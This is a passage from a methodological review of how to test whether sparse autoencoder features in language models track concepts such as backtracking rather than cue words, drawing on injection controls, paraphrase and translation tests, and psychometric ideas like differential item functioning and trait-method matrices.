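Taking the largest of eight effects rarely produces a false positive here. With 500 texts per group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so a feature that did not respond to the insertions would reach 0.2 in at least one of eight attempts less than 1% of the time. Chance therefore can't explain shares of 45% or more. However, the class describes a feature's response to the most effective insertion, not to a typical one.

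A more serious weakness is that Ma and colleagues had no control with unrelated tokens. They compared injected texts with untouched ones, but any three foreign tokens interrupt a text, and the interruption alone could activate some features. The position of the inserted tokens may matter too. In the one configuration for which they report it, putting the tokens at the start worked best for 69.7% of features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that some models have extremely large activations at the first position. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in activations, but only 3% when the first position is left out. In Gemma Scope 2, the release that supplied the Gemma 3 dictionaries for the injection test, they found that the unexplained share of the variance is about 2.1 times as high outside the dominant direction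 as overall. This suggests that Gemma 3 has a dominant direction too, but it does not show whether the first position causes that direction or whether the direction affected the injection results. Inserting equally common but unrelated tokens at the same positions would show, with little extra work, whether interruption or position explains the activation.

Recording only the highest activation in a text also favours features that respond to single tokens. A feature that reaches 8 on one word scores 8, while one that stays at 2 for twenty tokens of backtracking scores 2, though its total activation is five times as high. Wang and colleagues measured how much this choice matters for features that detect backtracking. At first they scored each document by its highest token activation. They then averaged activations within 128-token blocks, used the highest block average as the score, and reset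 the detection threshold so that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded it.

Changing how activations were combined reduced detection of backtracking by 31 percentage points for the feature from the ordinary token-level dictionary, and increased its rejection of texts with the cue words but no backtracking by 24 points. For another token-level design, the changes were within five points. Because this choice can heavily affect a feature's results, it makes sense to report results using both the maximum and the average activation.

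Averaging activations incorrectly can hide features specific to a category. The GPT-2 study at first included in its averages the padding tokens that bring short texts up to a common length, and it averaged the model's activations before passing them to the dictionary. With both mistakes, the search found almost no category-specific features. With both corrected, it found one for every category in every layer.

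A genuine concept feature might also respond somewhat to the cue alone, because the word "wait" makes a change of course more likely and a model that predicts text should take that into account. A feature that tracks backtracking could therefore rise slightly when "wait" appears in a web page. A small rise from injecting the word is compatible with a semantic feature, but a large one, especially one that matches the response to real examples, is hard to explain by the word's predictive value.

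### Searching for counterexamples

The context-dependent candidates did not respond to a few inserted tokens, but they might still respond to longer phrases or a style of writing. Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. Gemini received a feature's top tokens and several reasoning texts that activated it, with the activation on each token, and proposed a rule for when the feature might activate. It then wrote five texts that fit the rule but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the activating texts that kept the reasoning but changed the wording.

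The researchers ran all ten texts through the model under study. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half the highest level seen on reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that level. For a feature that had reached 600, the thresholds would be 300 and 30. The search stopped after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Gemini then used all the evidence to classify the feature.

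Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the 364 context-dependent candidates in the main configurations, at most 20 per configuration. None met their criteria for a reasoning feature, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of the verdicts. The same search covered 117 more features in the three additional models and also found none. Of the 153 features for which the number of search rounds is reported, 115 needed no more than two.

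The published examples, from one layer of Gemma 3 4B, show why injection had missed these features. Two of the features fire on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to", which is longer than the injected sequences, which had at most three tokens. One of the two reached about the same activation, 677, on a plan for solving a problem and on a description of wiping a table. "Context-dependent" is a misleading name for such a feature, because the context it depends on is slightly longer fixed wording. Other features responded to formal openings, first-person statements of intent, or sequence words such as "then" and "next".

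Some false positives are more convincing than others. "First, I need to put on my heavy coat" clearly involves little or no reasoning. But in another text, which begins "First, I need to hide before the guards come back," the narrator works out how to reach a ventilation shaft and open its grate. That is practical planning, which Wang and colleagues count as one of their five kinds of reasoning. Specifying beforehand whether plans of action count as reasoning would have prevented any dispute.

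Some paraphrases are doubtful tests because they drop the reasoning they were supposed to preserve. One feature fired on a passage in which the writer considers how to answer a question, but not on a supposed paraphrase that simply lists the benefits of machine learning in healthcare. The paraphrase keeps the subject but drops the deliberation, so a true reasoning feature might not have fired on it either. Other paraphrases are sound. For example, a calculation that divides nine cookies among three friends keeps every step when reworded, and the feature still did not fire on the new version.

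A search of this kind can also show only that errors exist, not how common they are. Suppose a feature fires wrongly on 10% of texts that contain its cue without the concept. A search that tried fifty such texts would have an 89% chance of finding at least three errors, yet the feature might still be good enough for some purposes. Once the search suggests a rival rule, researchers should therefore write new texts that fit the rule, without selecting them for their activations, and count how many activate the feature.

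### What the absence of reasoning features does and does not rule out

Ma and colleagues set strict criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. A feature that responded partly to reasoning and partly to the wording that usually accompanies it would fail, even if it were useful. This strictness is appropriate for the claim that a feature represents reasoning, but a feature that fails may still carry information about reasoning.

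The choice of candidates also limits the result. All of them came from comparing reasoning texts with ordinary texts, which favours features for whatever most reasoning texts share. Few kinds of reasoning appear in every solution, but a great many solutions contain "I need to". A feature for backtracking alone might therefore have too small an average difference to reach the top 100. Cutting the texts to 64 tokens probably made this worse, because solutions usually open by restating the problem and announcing a plan, and backtracking comes later.

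The candidate features also depended heavily on which collection was used. In the same layer of a Gemma 3 model, the mathematics problems and the general questions shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features. One would expect more overlap if the method had found features for reasoning itself. Ma and colleagues concede that the ordinary texts may have contained some reasoning, which would have made genuine reasoning features harder to pick out.

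Reasoning may also be spread over many features, none of which tracks it on its own. Ma and colleagues say their results don't exclude this, and their theorem about stable cues and varied wordings describes one way it could happen. A classifier that combines fifty features might detect backtracking accurately even though each feature fails the test. The result is thus strong evidence against labelling single features as "reasoning" based on a comparison between two corpora, but much weaker evidence about what dictionaries as a whole contain, and it doesn't show whether the models reason.

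### Crossing the concept with the cue

Comparing reasoning texts with ordinary texts changes the concept and the cue at the same time. To separate them, researchers need texts with both, with each alone, and with neither. For backtracking and the word "wait", the four kinds of text could be "Wait, that's wrong; try the other route", "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", "Please wait by the entrance" and "The museum opens at nine". Suppose that many texts of each kind give a feature these mean activations (the numbers are invented):

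| | Backtracking | No backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" present | 8 | 7 |
| "Wait" absent | 1 | 0 |

The cue's average effect, with and without backtracking, is ((8 − 1) + (7 − 0))/2 = 7. The concept's average effect, with and without the cue, is ((8 − 7) + (1 − 0))/2 = 1. The four means average 4, and their squared distances from 4 sum to 16 + 9 + 9 + 16 = 50. The cue accounts for 49 of this and the concept for 1, so the cue explains 98% of the variance among the four means.

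A comparison of texts that have both with texts that have neither gives a difference of 8, and nothing in that number shows where it comes from. Two other imaginary features would give exactly the same difference:

| | The feature follows the cue | The feature follows the concept | The feature needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Concept only | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Cue only | 7 | 1 | 0 |
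| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both minus neither | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cue only minus neither | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Both minus concept only | 7 | 1 | 8 |

The last three rows correspond to the stages of Ma and colleagues' study. Their candidate selection compares "both" with "neither", which can't tell the three features apart. Token injection compares "cue only" with "neither", which identifies the feature that follows the cue. But the feature that needs both cue and concept shows a difference of 0 in this test, so it looks even less dependent on the cue than the true concept feature. Only a comparison of "both" with "concept only", such as a paraphrase without the cue, shows that this feature depends on the cue. Feature 3 in the toy dictionary, which fires on "wait" and backtracking together, is an example.

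For the feature that needs both, the average effects of the cue and the concept are 4 each, the same as for a feature that adds separate responses to the two. It is therefore better to report all four means, not just the two effects. The 98% also doesn't account for variation among texts of the same kind. If activations within each group had a standard deviation of 5 and there were 50 texts per group, the standard error of each effect would be about 0.7. The cue effect of 7 would then be clearly different from zero, but the true concept effect, measured at 1, could easily be zero.

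Wang and colleagues ran a test close to this design. They had a language model write passages of about 280 to 420 words for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking and planning, and set aside 100 of each kind for testing. For each test passage, the model wrote one new passage with the same kind of reasoning but none of the usual cue words, and another on the same topic that kept words known to activate the features but contained no such reasoning. The researchers fixed the features and detection thresholds before generating these control passages, so they could not adjust them to the results. The backtracking features from token-level dictionaries detected fewer than 5% of the passages without cue words.

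Two of the design's four groups are imperfect. The original passages are not a pure "both" group, because the instructions called for a mixture and some passages contain no cue words. The texts with neither cue nor concept come from the Pile and don't match the other groups in topic, so a feature that tracks topic could activate on the other three groups but not on this one. Writing the "neither" texts on the same topics would prevent that.

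Searching any large corpus for "wait" will turn up texts that contain the cue without the concept of backtracking, such as timetables, recipes and instructions to visitors. To produce texts with the concept but no cue, a writer has to show someone changing course without using any familiar signal of backtracking.

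## Testing whether the feature survives a change of wording, script or language

Inserting "wait" into unrelated text shows whether the word alone activates a feature. The opposite test is to keep the meaning, change the form, and check whether the feature still activates. A backtracking feature that doesn't activate on the blocked-route sentence, or on a Russian or bulleted version of it, has missed a case of backtracking.

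Misses are harder to interpret than false alarms because the rewrite may have lost the meaning, the activation may have fallen just below a threshold, or the label may have been wrong. Much of the work therefore goes into preparing the rewrites.

### Building renderings that keep the meaning

| Rendering | What changes | What usually stays the same besides the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Transliteration | Script and tokens | Language, words and word order |
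| New layout, such as bullets | Markup and line breaks | Language, script and most words |
| Paraphrase | Words and sentence structure | Language and script |
| Translation | Language, and often script | Numbers and the order of ideas |
| Paraphrase in another language | Language, wording, and often script | Numbers |

Translation alone can't distinguish a feature for backtracking from a feature for the cue word, because the cue is translated as well. "Wait, that's wrong" becomes "Čekaj, to nije tačno" in Serbian, and "čekaj" means "wait". A feature for the word "wait" in many languages would fire on both sentences. At least one rendering should therefore leave out the cue, as the sentence about the blocked route does.

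Small edits to a prompt are an easy test for a feature to pass. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, applied six kinds of change to 1,000 prompts and recorded the activations of 27 SAEs. Some changes added irrelevant context or wrapped the prompt in a format, while others altered only punctuation or a few words. In all 27 SAEs, context and wrappers produced larger recurring shifts in activation than the small edits did. A feature that passes the small-edit test may therefore still fail when the same request is put in a template. However, not every shift is a failure, because irrelevant context adds content that some features should respond to.

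Language models can write the paraphrases if the instructions are strict. For English paraphrases, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses a prompt that requires the model to keep names, numbers and grammatical gender, and to stay within 30% of the original length. The prompt also forbids changing the strength of a claim, so "sometimes" may not become "often", nor an "outbreak" an "epidemic".

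### Checking the renderings

A similarity filter can automatically catch the paraphrases that stray furthest from the source's meaning. Karne used LaBSE, a model that gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors even when they are in different languages, and rejected any paraphrase whose cosine similarity to its source was below 0.80. About a third of the English paraphrases needed more than one attempt to pass.

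Native speakers then judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases, 90.7% of the Russian and 70.7% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest, usually by changing one to three words. They found a change of meaning in 74 of the 300 Serbian paraphrases, even though all 300 had passed the filter. The filter can miss such changes because a sentence with a reversed negation still has the same topic and nearly the same words. Without the human check, these paraphrases could have produced misses caused by translation errors rather than by the feature.

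The two human validators for Serbian also disagreed on 23 of the 100 sentences they both judged, mostly over whether a borderline paraphrase needed a small fix.

### Computing a miss rate

The usual starting point is a set of texts on which the feature fires. For each kind of rendering,

miss rate = (renderings on which the feature does not fire) / (all renderings of those texts)

If a feature fires on 50 English sentences but fails on 5 of their 50 English paraphrases and 15 of their 50 Serbian translations, its miss rates are 10% and 30%. The paraphrase rate is the baseline, because it measures how often the feature fails when only the wording changes.

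A low miss rate means little by itself, because a feature that fires on everything never misses. The test also needs unrelated texts of similar length in the same language and script. A feature with no misses in ten renderings could still have a true miss rate of up to 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). It takes 59 renderings without a miss to bring that limit below 5%.

Starting from texts that activate the feature also leaves out every example of the concept on which the feature doesn't fire, including those where a more specific feature fires instead because of absorption. To find these, researchers need texts that people have chosen as examples of the concept without looking at activations.

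### Serbian and its two scripts

Serbian speakers write their language in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. For example, "Чекај" and "Čekaj" are the same word. The script can therefore change while the language, wording and meaning stay the same. Karne notes that earlier work romanized other languages and found that this activated a largely different set of features. But models rarely see romanized text in those languages, so that comparison changed both the script and how natural the text was.

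Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations of news, educational texts and travel guides. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. For each version, the test set also includes a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, making 3,600 texts in total. Karne ran them through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which features of a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary were active at the last token, layer by layer.

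The measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. The last column of the table converts each index into a count, assuming every text activates 22 features, about the average at layer 31.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
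| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, wording and language | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and the meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

Two texts that share only their meaning have about seven more features in common than unrelated texts do, which is good evidence that some features follow content across languages. The overlap was highest in the lower-middle layers, where it reached 0.57. Tokenization explains little of the effect of script. The Cyrillic version has about 15% more tokens than the Latin one, but differences in token count accounted for only 3% of the variation in overlap.

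Changing the script can have a larger effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, with a different family of dictionaries, the feature overlap between the two Serbian scripts averaged 0.48, although the general pattern was similar.

### Do the labels hold in Serbian?

Karne then tested individual features at four layers, using labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. A feature qualified for a given sentence if it fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and if a language model judged that its label described content instead of form. The miss rates were:

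| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic divided by Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

Karne's main figure is that misses are up to four times as frequent in Serbian as within English. It comes from layer 53, where the miss rate averages 30.1% across the two Serbian scripts and 7.3% for English paraphrases. The ratio is only 1.4 at layer 16, and the Serbian rate at layer 53 is about double the rate for Russian originals. The difference between the two Serbian scripts is smaller but easier to interpret, because meaning can't explain it. It also appeared in the deeper layers of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, where the ratio reached 1.33, and less clearly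 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

Even in the worst case, the features responded mostly to content. At layer 53 they fired on 65% of the Serbian Cyrillic versions but only 4% of unrelated Serbian Cyrillic sentences. At layer 16 they fired on about 22% of unrelated sentences, so some of their apparent reliability at that layer may come from features that fire on many texts regardless of content.

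The overlaps and the miss rates are compatible because many features can carry over between languages even though any one of them may fail in a particular language. An overlap of 0.39 means that about 12 of 22 features carry over from English to Russian, far more than chance would produce. The label test takes features that did carry over and checks them in Serbian, where about a quarter fail.

Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most often in training. English makes up 40% to 45% of the pages in recent web crawls, Russian 6% to 7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%. An estimated 70% of Serbian text is in Latin script. Miss rates are lower for the more common kinds of text, as Karne's explanation predicts. But three languages are too few to establish the cause, and the web crawls only approximate Gemma's training data.

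### How far Karne's results reach

The study reads features only at the last token, which in most of the published examples is a full stop. A feature that fires on the word "skier" but not at the end of the sentence counts as inactive. The miss rates therefore reflect only what is still active at the end of a sentence, and may not apply to a monitor that reads every token.

The selection of features also favours English and Russian. Some features will have qualified because they happened to land just above their thresholds in those two languages. Such a feature is more likely to fire on an English paraphrase or a Russian original than on a Serbian version, because the paraphrase and the original are each close to one of the qualifying texts. Karne therefore treats the sizes of the cross-language gaps as upper bounds. The ratio between the Serbian scripts largely avoids this problem, since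 neither script was used in the selection.

The results also apply to groups of features and provide little evidence about any single one. At layer 53, the test covered 1,392 feature-sentence pairs from 555 different features, an average of about 2.5 sentences per feature.

The most serious complication is that a feature's label may not describe the sentence the feature missed. In Karne's check of 60 misses, the labels fitted the features' top examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but missed the Serbian Cyrillic version. The sentence hardly concerns emergency preparedness, so the label was already a poor fit for the English and Russian versions, and the miss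 is weak evidence about whether the feature detects that concept in Serbian Cyrillic.

Multiplying the miss rates by 0.58 would not correct them, because a corrected rate also depends on how often the concept was present in the successful cases, and Karne checked only the misses. A single annotator did the checking and could see the layer and the script. A better test would have people mark which sentences contain the concept before anyone looks at the activations.

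### Generating new texts like the old ones

Researchers can also test features without using labels. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that already activate it. They collected 15 activating examples per feature, had a language model write ten new texts like them, and estimated sensitivity as the fraction of new texts that activated the feature.

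In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Chance may account for some of the 82, since a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 has a 3% probability of firing on five or fewer of ten texts, but it can't account for the 23. So a good label score does not guarantee that a feature fires reliably, although such failures were uncommon.

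People who didn't know where the texts came from rated 79% of the failed new texts indistinguishable from the feature's activating examples, compared with 83% of real activating examples, so poor new texts were not the main cause of the failures. Of eight well-labelled features with a sensitivity of zero, though, three may have failed because the words that were supposed to activate them came at the very start of the new texts.

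High sensitivity is not evidence that a feature is semantic, because the language model is prompted to write texts that preserve every consistent trait of the examples, including formatting and punctuation. If all the examples contain the word "resource", the new texts will contain it too, and a detector for that word can score 1.0. Testing for meaning would require prompting for texts that keep the content but avoid the words the examples share.

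Tian and colleagues also excluded features that stopped firing on their own examples when those examples were cut to about 20 tokens. This removed 51% of the features they examined in the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries and 79% in the largest. They acknowledge that the filter may favour simple features. It probably removes some features that need a long passage to establish a meaning.

### Misses at the edge of the active set

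A paraphrase can deactivate a feature without removing the information the feature responds to. In a top-k dictionary, this can happen when other features move ahead of it and push it out of the top k. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that ranked 128th in a dictionary with k = 128. After a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content, it ranked 155th and no longer counted as active.

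In a GPT-2 dictionary with k = 128, features that fire rarely stayed active on about 58% of paraphrases, compared with about 96% for common features. The active features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time. These figures come from activations averaged over a whole text, but the dictionary was trained on single-token activations, so token-level rates may differ.

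Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the rare features' average from 0.645 to 0.497, and the number of features in the dictionary made little difference. Tian and colleagues instead found that sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries and slightly higher when more features were active. The two results may not conflict, because Tian and colleagues mostly studied other designs, left out rare features, and used new texts that could repeat the examples' words. But the results don't support a general rule about which settings make features robust.

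Researchers should record the feature's score before the cut-off as well as whether it fires. If the score hardly changes between the original and the paraphrase, the miss is mostly due to competition. In JumpReLU dictionaries, such as those Karne used, a feature just above its threshold can drop out similarly. At layer 31, about 12% of active features were within 10% of their thresholds, so small fluctuations could explain some of Karne's misses, but probably not most.

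### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

Psychologists face a similar problem when they translate a questionnaire or give one test to different groups. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defined the property that such a test should have. If y is the observed score, η the trait and g the group, then in the notation that Wu, Li and Zumbo use,

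F(y | η, g) = F(y | η)

Here F is the distribution of scores. Once the trait is known, the group provides no further information about the score.

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a violation of this condition by a single item. Wyman and Zhang (2026), in *Consensus Among Differential Item Functioning Effect Size Measures*, express it as

P(X = 1 | F, θ) ≠ P(X = 1 | R, θ)

X = 1 means a correct or positive answer, θ is the level of the trait, and F and R now stand for the focal group (the one under examination) and the reference group. People of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering the item correctly.

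For a learned feature, the item is the feature, a positive answer is an activation, the groups are renderings, and the trait level is how strongly a text expresses the concept. Suppose people have sorted texts into three levels of backtracking, with 100 texts per level in each language. A backtracking feature fires on these shares of them (the numbers are invented):

| Backtracking in the text | English | Serbian Cyrillic | Difference |
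|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 0 points |
| Brief | 70% | 40% | −30 points |
| Extended | 95% | 90% | −5 points |

The feature shows differential item functioning (DIF), meaning here that it detects backtracking at different rates in different languages. It misses 17.5% of the 200 English texts with backtracking and 35% of the 200 in Serbian Cyrillic.

A comparison of a feature's firing rates across languages has to hold the trait level constant. Suppose a feature fires on 3%, 70% and 95% of texts at three levels of the trait in both languages, so it has no differential item functioning (DIF). It would fire on 67% of an English sample with 20% of texts at the first level and 40% at each of the others, but on only 32% of a Serbian sample with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Psychometricians call a real difference in the trait between groups "impact". Comparing ordinary English and Serbian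 web pages would mix impact with DIF. Translating the same sentences removes impact by giving both samples the same mix of trait levels.

Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, proposed a way to combine the levels into one estimate:

α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

At each level, A and B are the numbers of English texts that do and don't activate the feature, C and D are the same numbers for Serbian, and N is the total. For the table above,

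α = (291 + 4,200 + 950) / (291 + 1,200 + 450) = 2.8

At the same level of backtracking, the odds that the feature fires are about 2.8 times as high in English. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) reports that the Educational Testing Service, an American test publisher, used this procedure to detect DIF and a second one, standardization, to describe it. Standardization averages the differences between the groups across levels. With equal weights, the result here is −11.7 percentage points, which is easier to relate to a miss rate than an odds ratio is.

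An average can hide how the gap between languages varies, though. Differential item functioning (DIF) is uniform if the gap is the same at every level of the concept and nonuniform if it varies. In factor models, according to *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)*, unequal intercepts correspond to uniform DIF and unequal loadings to nonuniform DIF. Suppose the feature has a threshold of 3 and scores 4θ in English but 2θ in Serbian Cyrillic, where θ is the level of the concept in the text. The DIF is nonuniform because the gap grows with θ. A text with θ = 1 scores 4 in English and fires, but scores 2 in Cyrillic and doesn't. With θ = 2, the scores are 8 and 4, and both texts fire. The feature follows the concept in both languages but misses weak cases in Cyrillic. A lower threshold for Cyrillic would catch these cases but might cause more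 false alarms.

*Performance differences with and without differential item functioning* treats DIF as necessary but not sufficient for bias, because bias also requires an explanation of the difference. Meredith argued that item bias probably depends on irrelevant latent variables. In Karne's study, the model's familiarity with Serbian Cyrillic could be one such variable.

### Surface feature or narrow concept?

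A miss can have several causes, and the pattern across renderings helps to tell them apart.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The feature fires only when one word or mark is present, even without the concept | Surface feature | Name the word or mark in the label |
| It needs both the concept and a particular cue | Mixed feature | Name both in the label |
| It survives every rewording in English but fails in other languages | Concept with a limited range | State the languages in the label |
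| It fails on one kind of example, whatever the wording | Narrower concept | Rewrite the label and test it on new texts |
| Its score falls only slightly, to just below the cut-off | Threshold or competition | Report the scores as well as the misses |
| The missed texts don't contain the concept | Wrong label | Find out what the activating texts share |

When a feature fails to fire on some examples of a concept, this is evidence of a surface feature only if a rule about form predicts where it fires. Suppose a feature fires on 48 of 50 examples of backtracking that contain "wait" and on 2 of 50 that don't. If it also fires on most texts like "Please wait by the entrance", the presence of the word predicts nearly all of its firing. Another feature might fire on 45 of 50 changes of route, in any wording, and on 3 of 50 changes of approach in mathematical proofs. The label "backtracking" is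 too broad for this feature, but the examples it fires on differ in meaning from those it misses. "Changing a planned route" may be an accurate label, and the feature would then be semantic under that narrower label.

A feature that works in some languages but not others falls between a surface-form feature and a fully general semantic one. For example, a feature that fires on backtracking in English and Russian but rarely in Serbian Cyrillic doesn't follow script alone, since it doesn't fire on unrelated English and Russian sentences. It detects backtracking in a limited range of languages, so it would be wrong to call it either a "wait" detector or a general backtracking detector.

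Researchers should check which other features fire on the missed texts before concluding that the dictionary has lost the concept there. Karne suggests that a more general feature may fire instead when the model is less certain about a rare kind of text. If a feature for backtracking fires on the English versions and a broader one for changes of plan fires on the Serbian versions, the dictionary still represents the change of plan in both languages, but under different labels.

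## Building a trait-method matrix for features

A feature can fire through every change of wording and still have the wrong label. Suppose a feature labelled "backtracking" fires on the blocked-route sentence in English, in Serbian and in bullet points. It may be responding to hesitation, which often comes just before a change of course. Tests that check one feature against one concept can't detect this error, but a trait-method matrix can, because it covers several concepts, each expressed in several ways, and compares all the correlations.

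### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a trait-method unit, meaning that its scores reflect both the trait and the way of measuring it. One method alone can't separate the two, as Thorndike's ratings of teachers showed. The smallest design that can has two traits and two methods. For anxiety and anger, measured by questionnaire and by friends' ratings, it gives four kinds of correlation:

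| | Same method | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait | Anxiety by questionnaire, measured twice (reliability) | Anxiety by questionnaire and anxiety by friends' ratings |
| Different traits | Anxiety and anger, both by questionnaire | Anxiety by questionnaire and anger by friends' ratings |

Campbell and Fiske illustrate the method with an invented matrix of three traits and three methods. This is the part for traits A and B and methods 1 and 2, with reliabilities in brackets:

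| | A, method 1 | B, method 1 | A, method 2 | B, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, method 1 | (0.89) | | | |
| B, method 1 | 0.51 | (0.89) | | |
| A, method 2 | 0.57 | 0.22 | (0.93) | |
| B, method 2 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | (0.94) |

They propose four criteria:

1. **Convergence.** Two methods of measuring the same trait should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing. Here both correlations are 0.57.
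2. **Separation across methods.** The same-trait correlation should exceed the correlations between measures that differ in both trait and method. Here 0.57 exceeds 0.22.
3. **Separation within a method.** It should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Here 0.57 exceeds 0.51 for method 1, but not 0.68 for method 2. Campbell and Fiske consider this failure typical of real tests.
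4. **A stable pattern.** The traits should relate to one another in the same way whichever methods measure them. This takes at least three traits. In the full matrix, A is closer to B than to C under every method.

Convergence is convergent evidence, and the other three criteria concern discriminant evidence.

The matrix also gives an estimate of method variance. Suppose each standardized score is the sum of a trait part, a method part and error, and that the trait parts don't correlate with the method parts. Then

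r(A₁, B₁) = cov(A, B) + var(M₁)

r(A₁, B₂) = cov(A, B) + cov(M₁, M₂)

where M₁ and M₂ are the method parts. The difference, 0.51 − 0.22 = 0.29, is the variance due to method 1 beyond what it shares with method 2. If the methods don't correlate negatively, at least 29% of the variance in method 1's scores comes from the method. The comparison assumes that the tests are about equally reliable.

Real tests often did badly. In a 1934 study, Kelley and Krey measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive through ratings by classmates and through a word-association test. Within the classmates' ratings, different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, almost as high as the ratings' reliabilities of 0.74 to 0.89. Across the two methods, measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.13, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.16. Only school drive, at 0.16, exceeded all its comparison values across methods,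 and these four were the most valid of the eight traits in the study. The association test's low reliability doesn't explain the result. Given the reliabilities for honesty, 0.80 and 0.38, the two measures could have correlated at up to √(0.80 × 0.38) = 0.55. Classmates apparently based their ratings of all four traits on one general opinion of each child.

The criteria are demanding but can be met. Campbell and Fiske's best data were ratings of 124 clinical psychology students by the students themselves, their teammates and the assessment staff. Of 22 traits, 13 had same-trait correlations significantly above the comparison values for every pair of methods. Even so, students' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated slightly better with teammates' ratings of their talkativeness (0.48) than of their assertiveness (0.46).

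### Carrying the design over to features

No published study appears to have completed a trait-method matrix for SAE features, so using one is still a proposal. Existing work resembles the partial matrices that Campbell and Fiske found in psychology, where researchers usually reported one trait measured by two methods or several traits measured by one.

In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for features that distinguish high from low levels of five personality traits in an 8-billion-parameter model. For each trait they used 500 pairs of reactions to the same situation, one high in the trait and one low. The conscientiousness feature fired on 347 of the high reactions and 31 of the low ones. After a thorough rewording, it fired on 349 and 20. For neuroticism, the rewording reduced the difference between the high and low counts from 274 to 151.

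This is good convergent evidence, but each feature was tested only on its own trait. Kind and well-organized behaviour both make a good impression, so a feature for favourable descriptions could separate high from low on both agreeableness and conscientiousness, which would be a halo effect. Running all five features on all five sets of pairs would reveal it.

A full design needs cases, traits and methods. The cases are people in psychology, but for features they can be scenarios, such as short stories about someone carrying out a task. The traits are the concepts of backtracking, hesitation and danger, each with a candidate feature. The methods are four versions of each scenario: prose with the usual cues, prose without them, a translation, and a version with bulleted markup. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) also treats paraphrase and translation as methods when evaluating whole models.

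Suppose the writers set each of three concepts at one of four levels, from absent to strong. That gives 64 combinations, and writing three scenarios for each gives 192 scenarios. Because every combination occurs equally often, the concepts don't correlate across the scenarios. Psychologists lack this advantage because they can't assign people levels of courtesy and honesty. Some researchers already prepare data this way. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), for example, trains some of its probes only on data without correlations between concepts.

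Two writers then produce each rendering independently, so the agreement between their texts measures reliability. Each text yields one activation per feature, such as the maximum or the average over its tokens. Three features in four renderings make 12 variables and 66 correlations. Of these correlations, 18 pair the same feature in different renderings, 12 pair different features in the same rendering, and 36 pair different features in different renderings.

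The choice of concepts determines what the matrix can show because, as Campbell and Fiske point out, a trait can be shown to be distinct only from the other traits in the matrix. Social poise is easy to distinguish from an interest in art, but comparing it with leadership is harder and more useful. Likewise, comparing backtracking with hesitation is more useful than the easy comparison with danger. Freiesleben (2026) goes further in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, arguing that a concept such as reasoning gets its meaning from its relations to neighbouring concepts. On that view, people who can't say how backtracking differs from hesitation don't yet have a definite claim to test.

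### A worked example

The following invented matrix covers two of the four renderings, prose with cues and prose without them. Reliabilities are in brackets.

| | Backtracking, cues | Hesitation, cues | Danger, cues | Backtracking, no cues | Hesitation, no cues | Danger, no cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking, cues | (0.66) | | | | | |
| Hesitation, cues | 0.55 | (0.65) | | | | |
| Danger, cues | 0.15 | 0.12 | (0.73) | | | |
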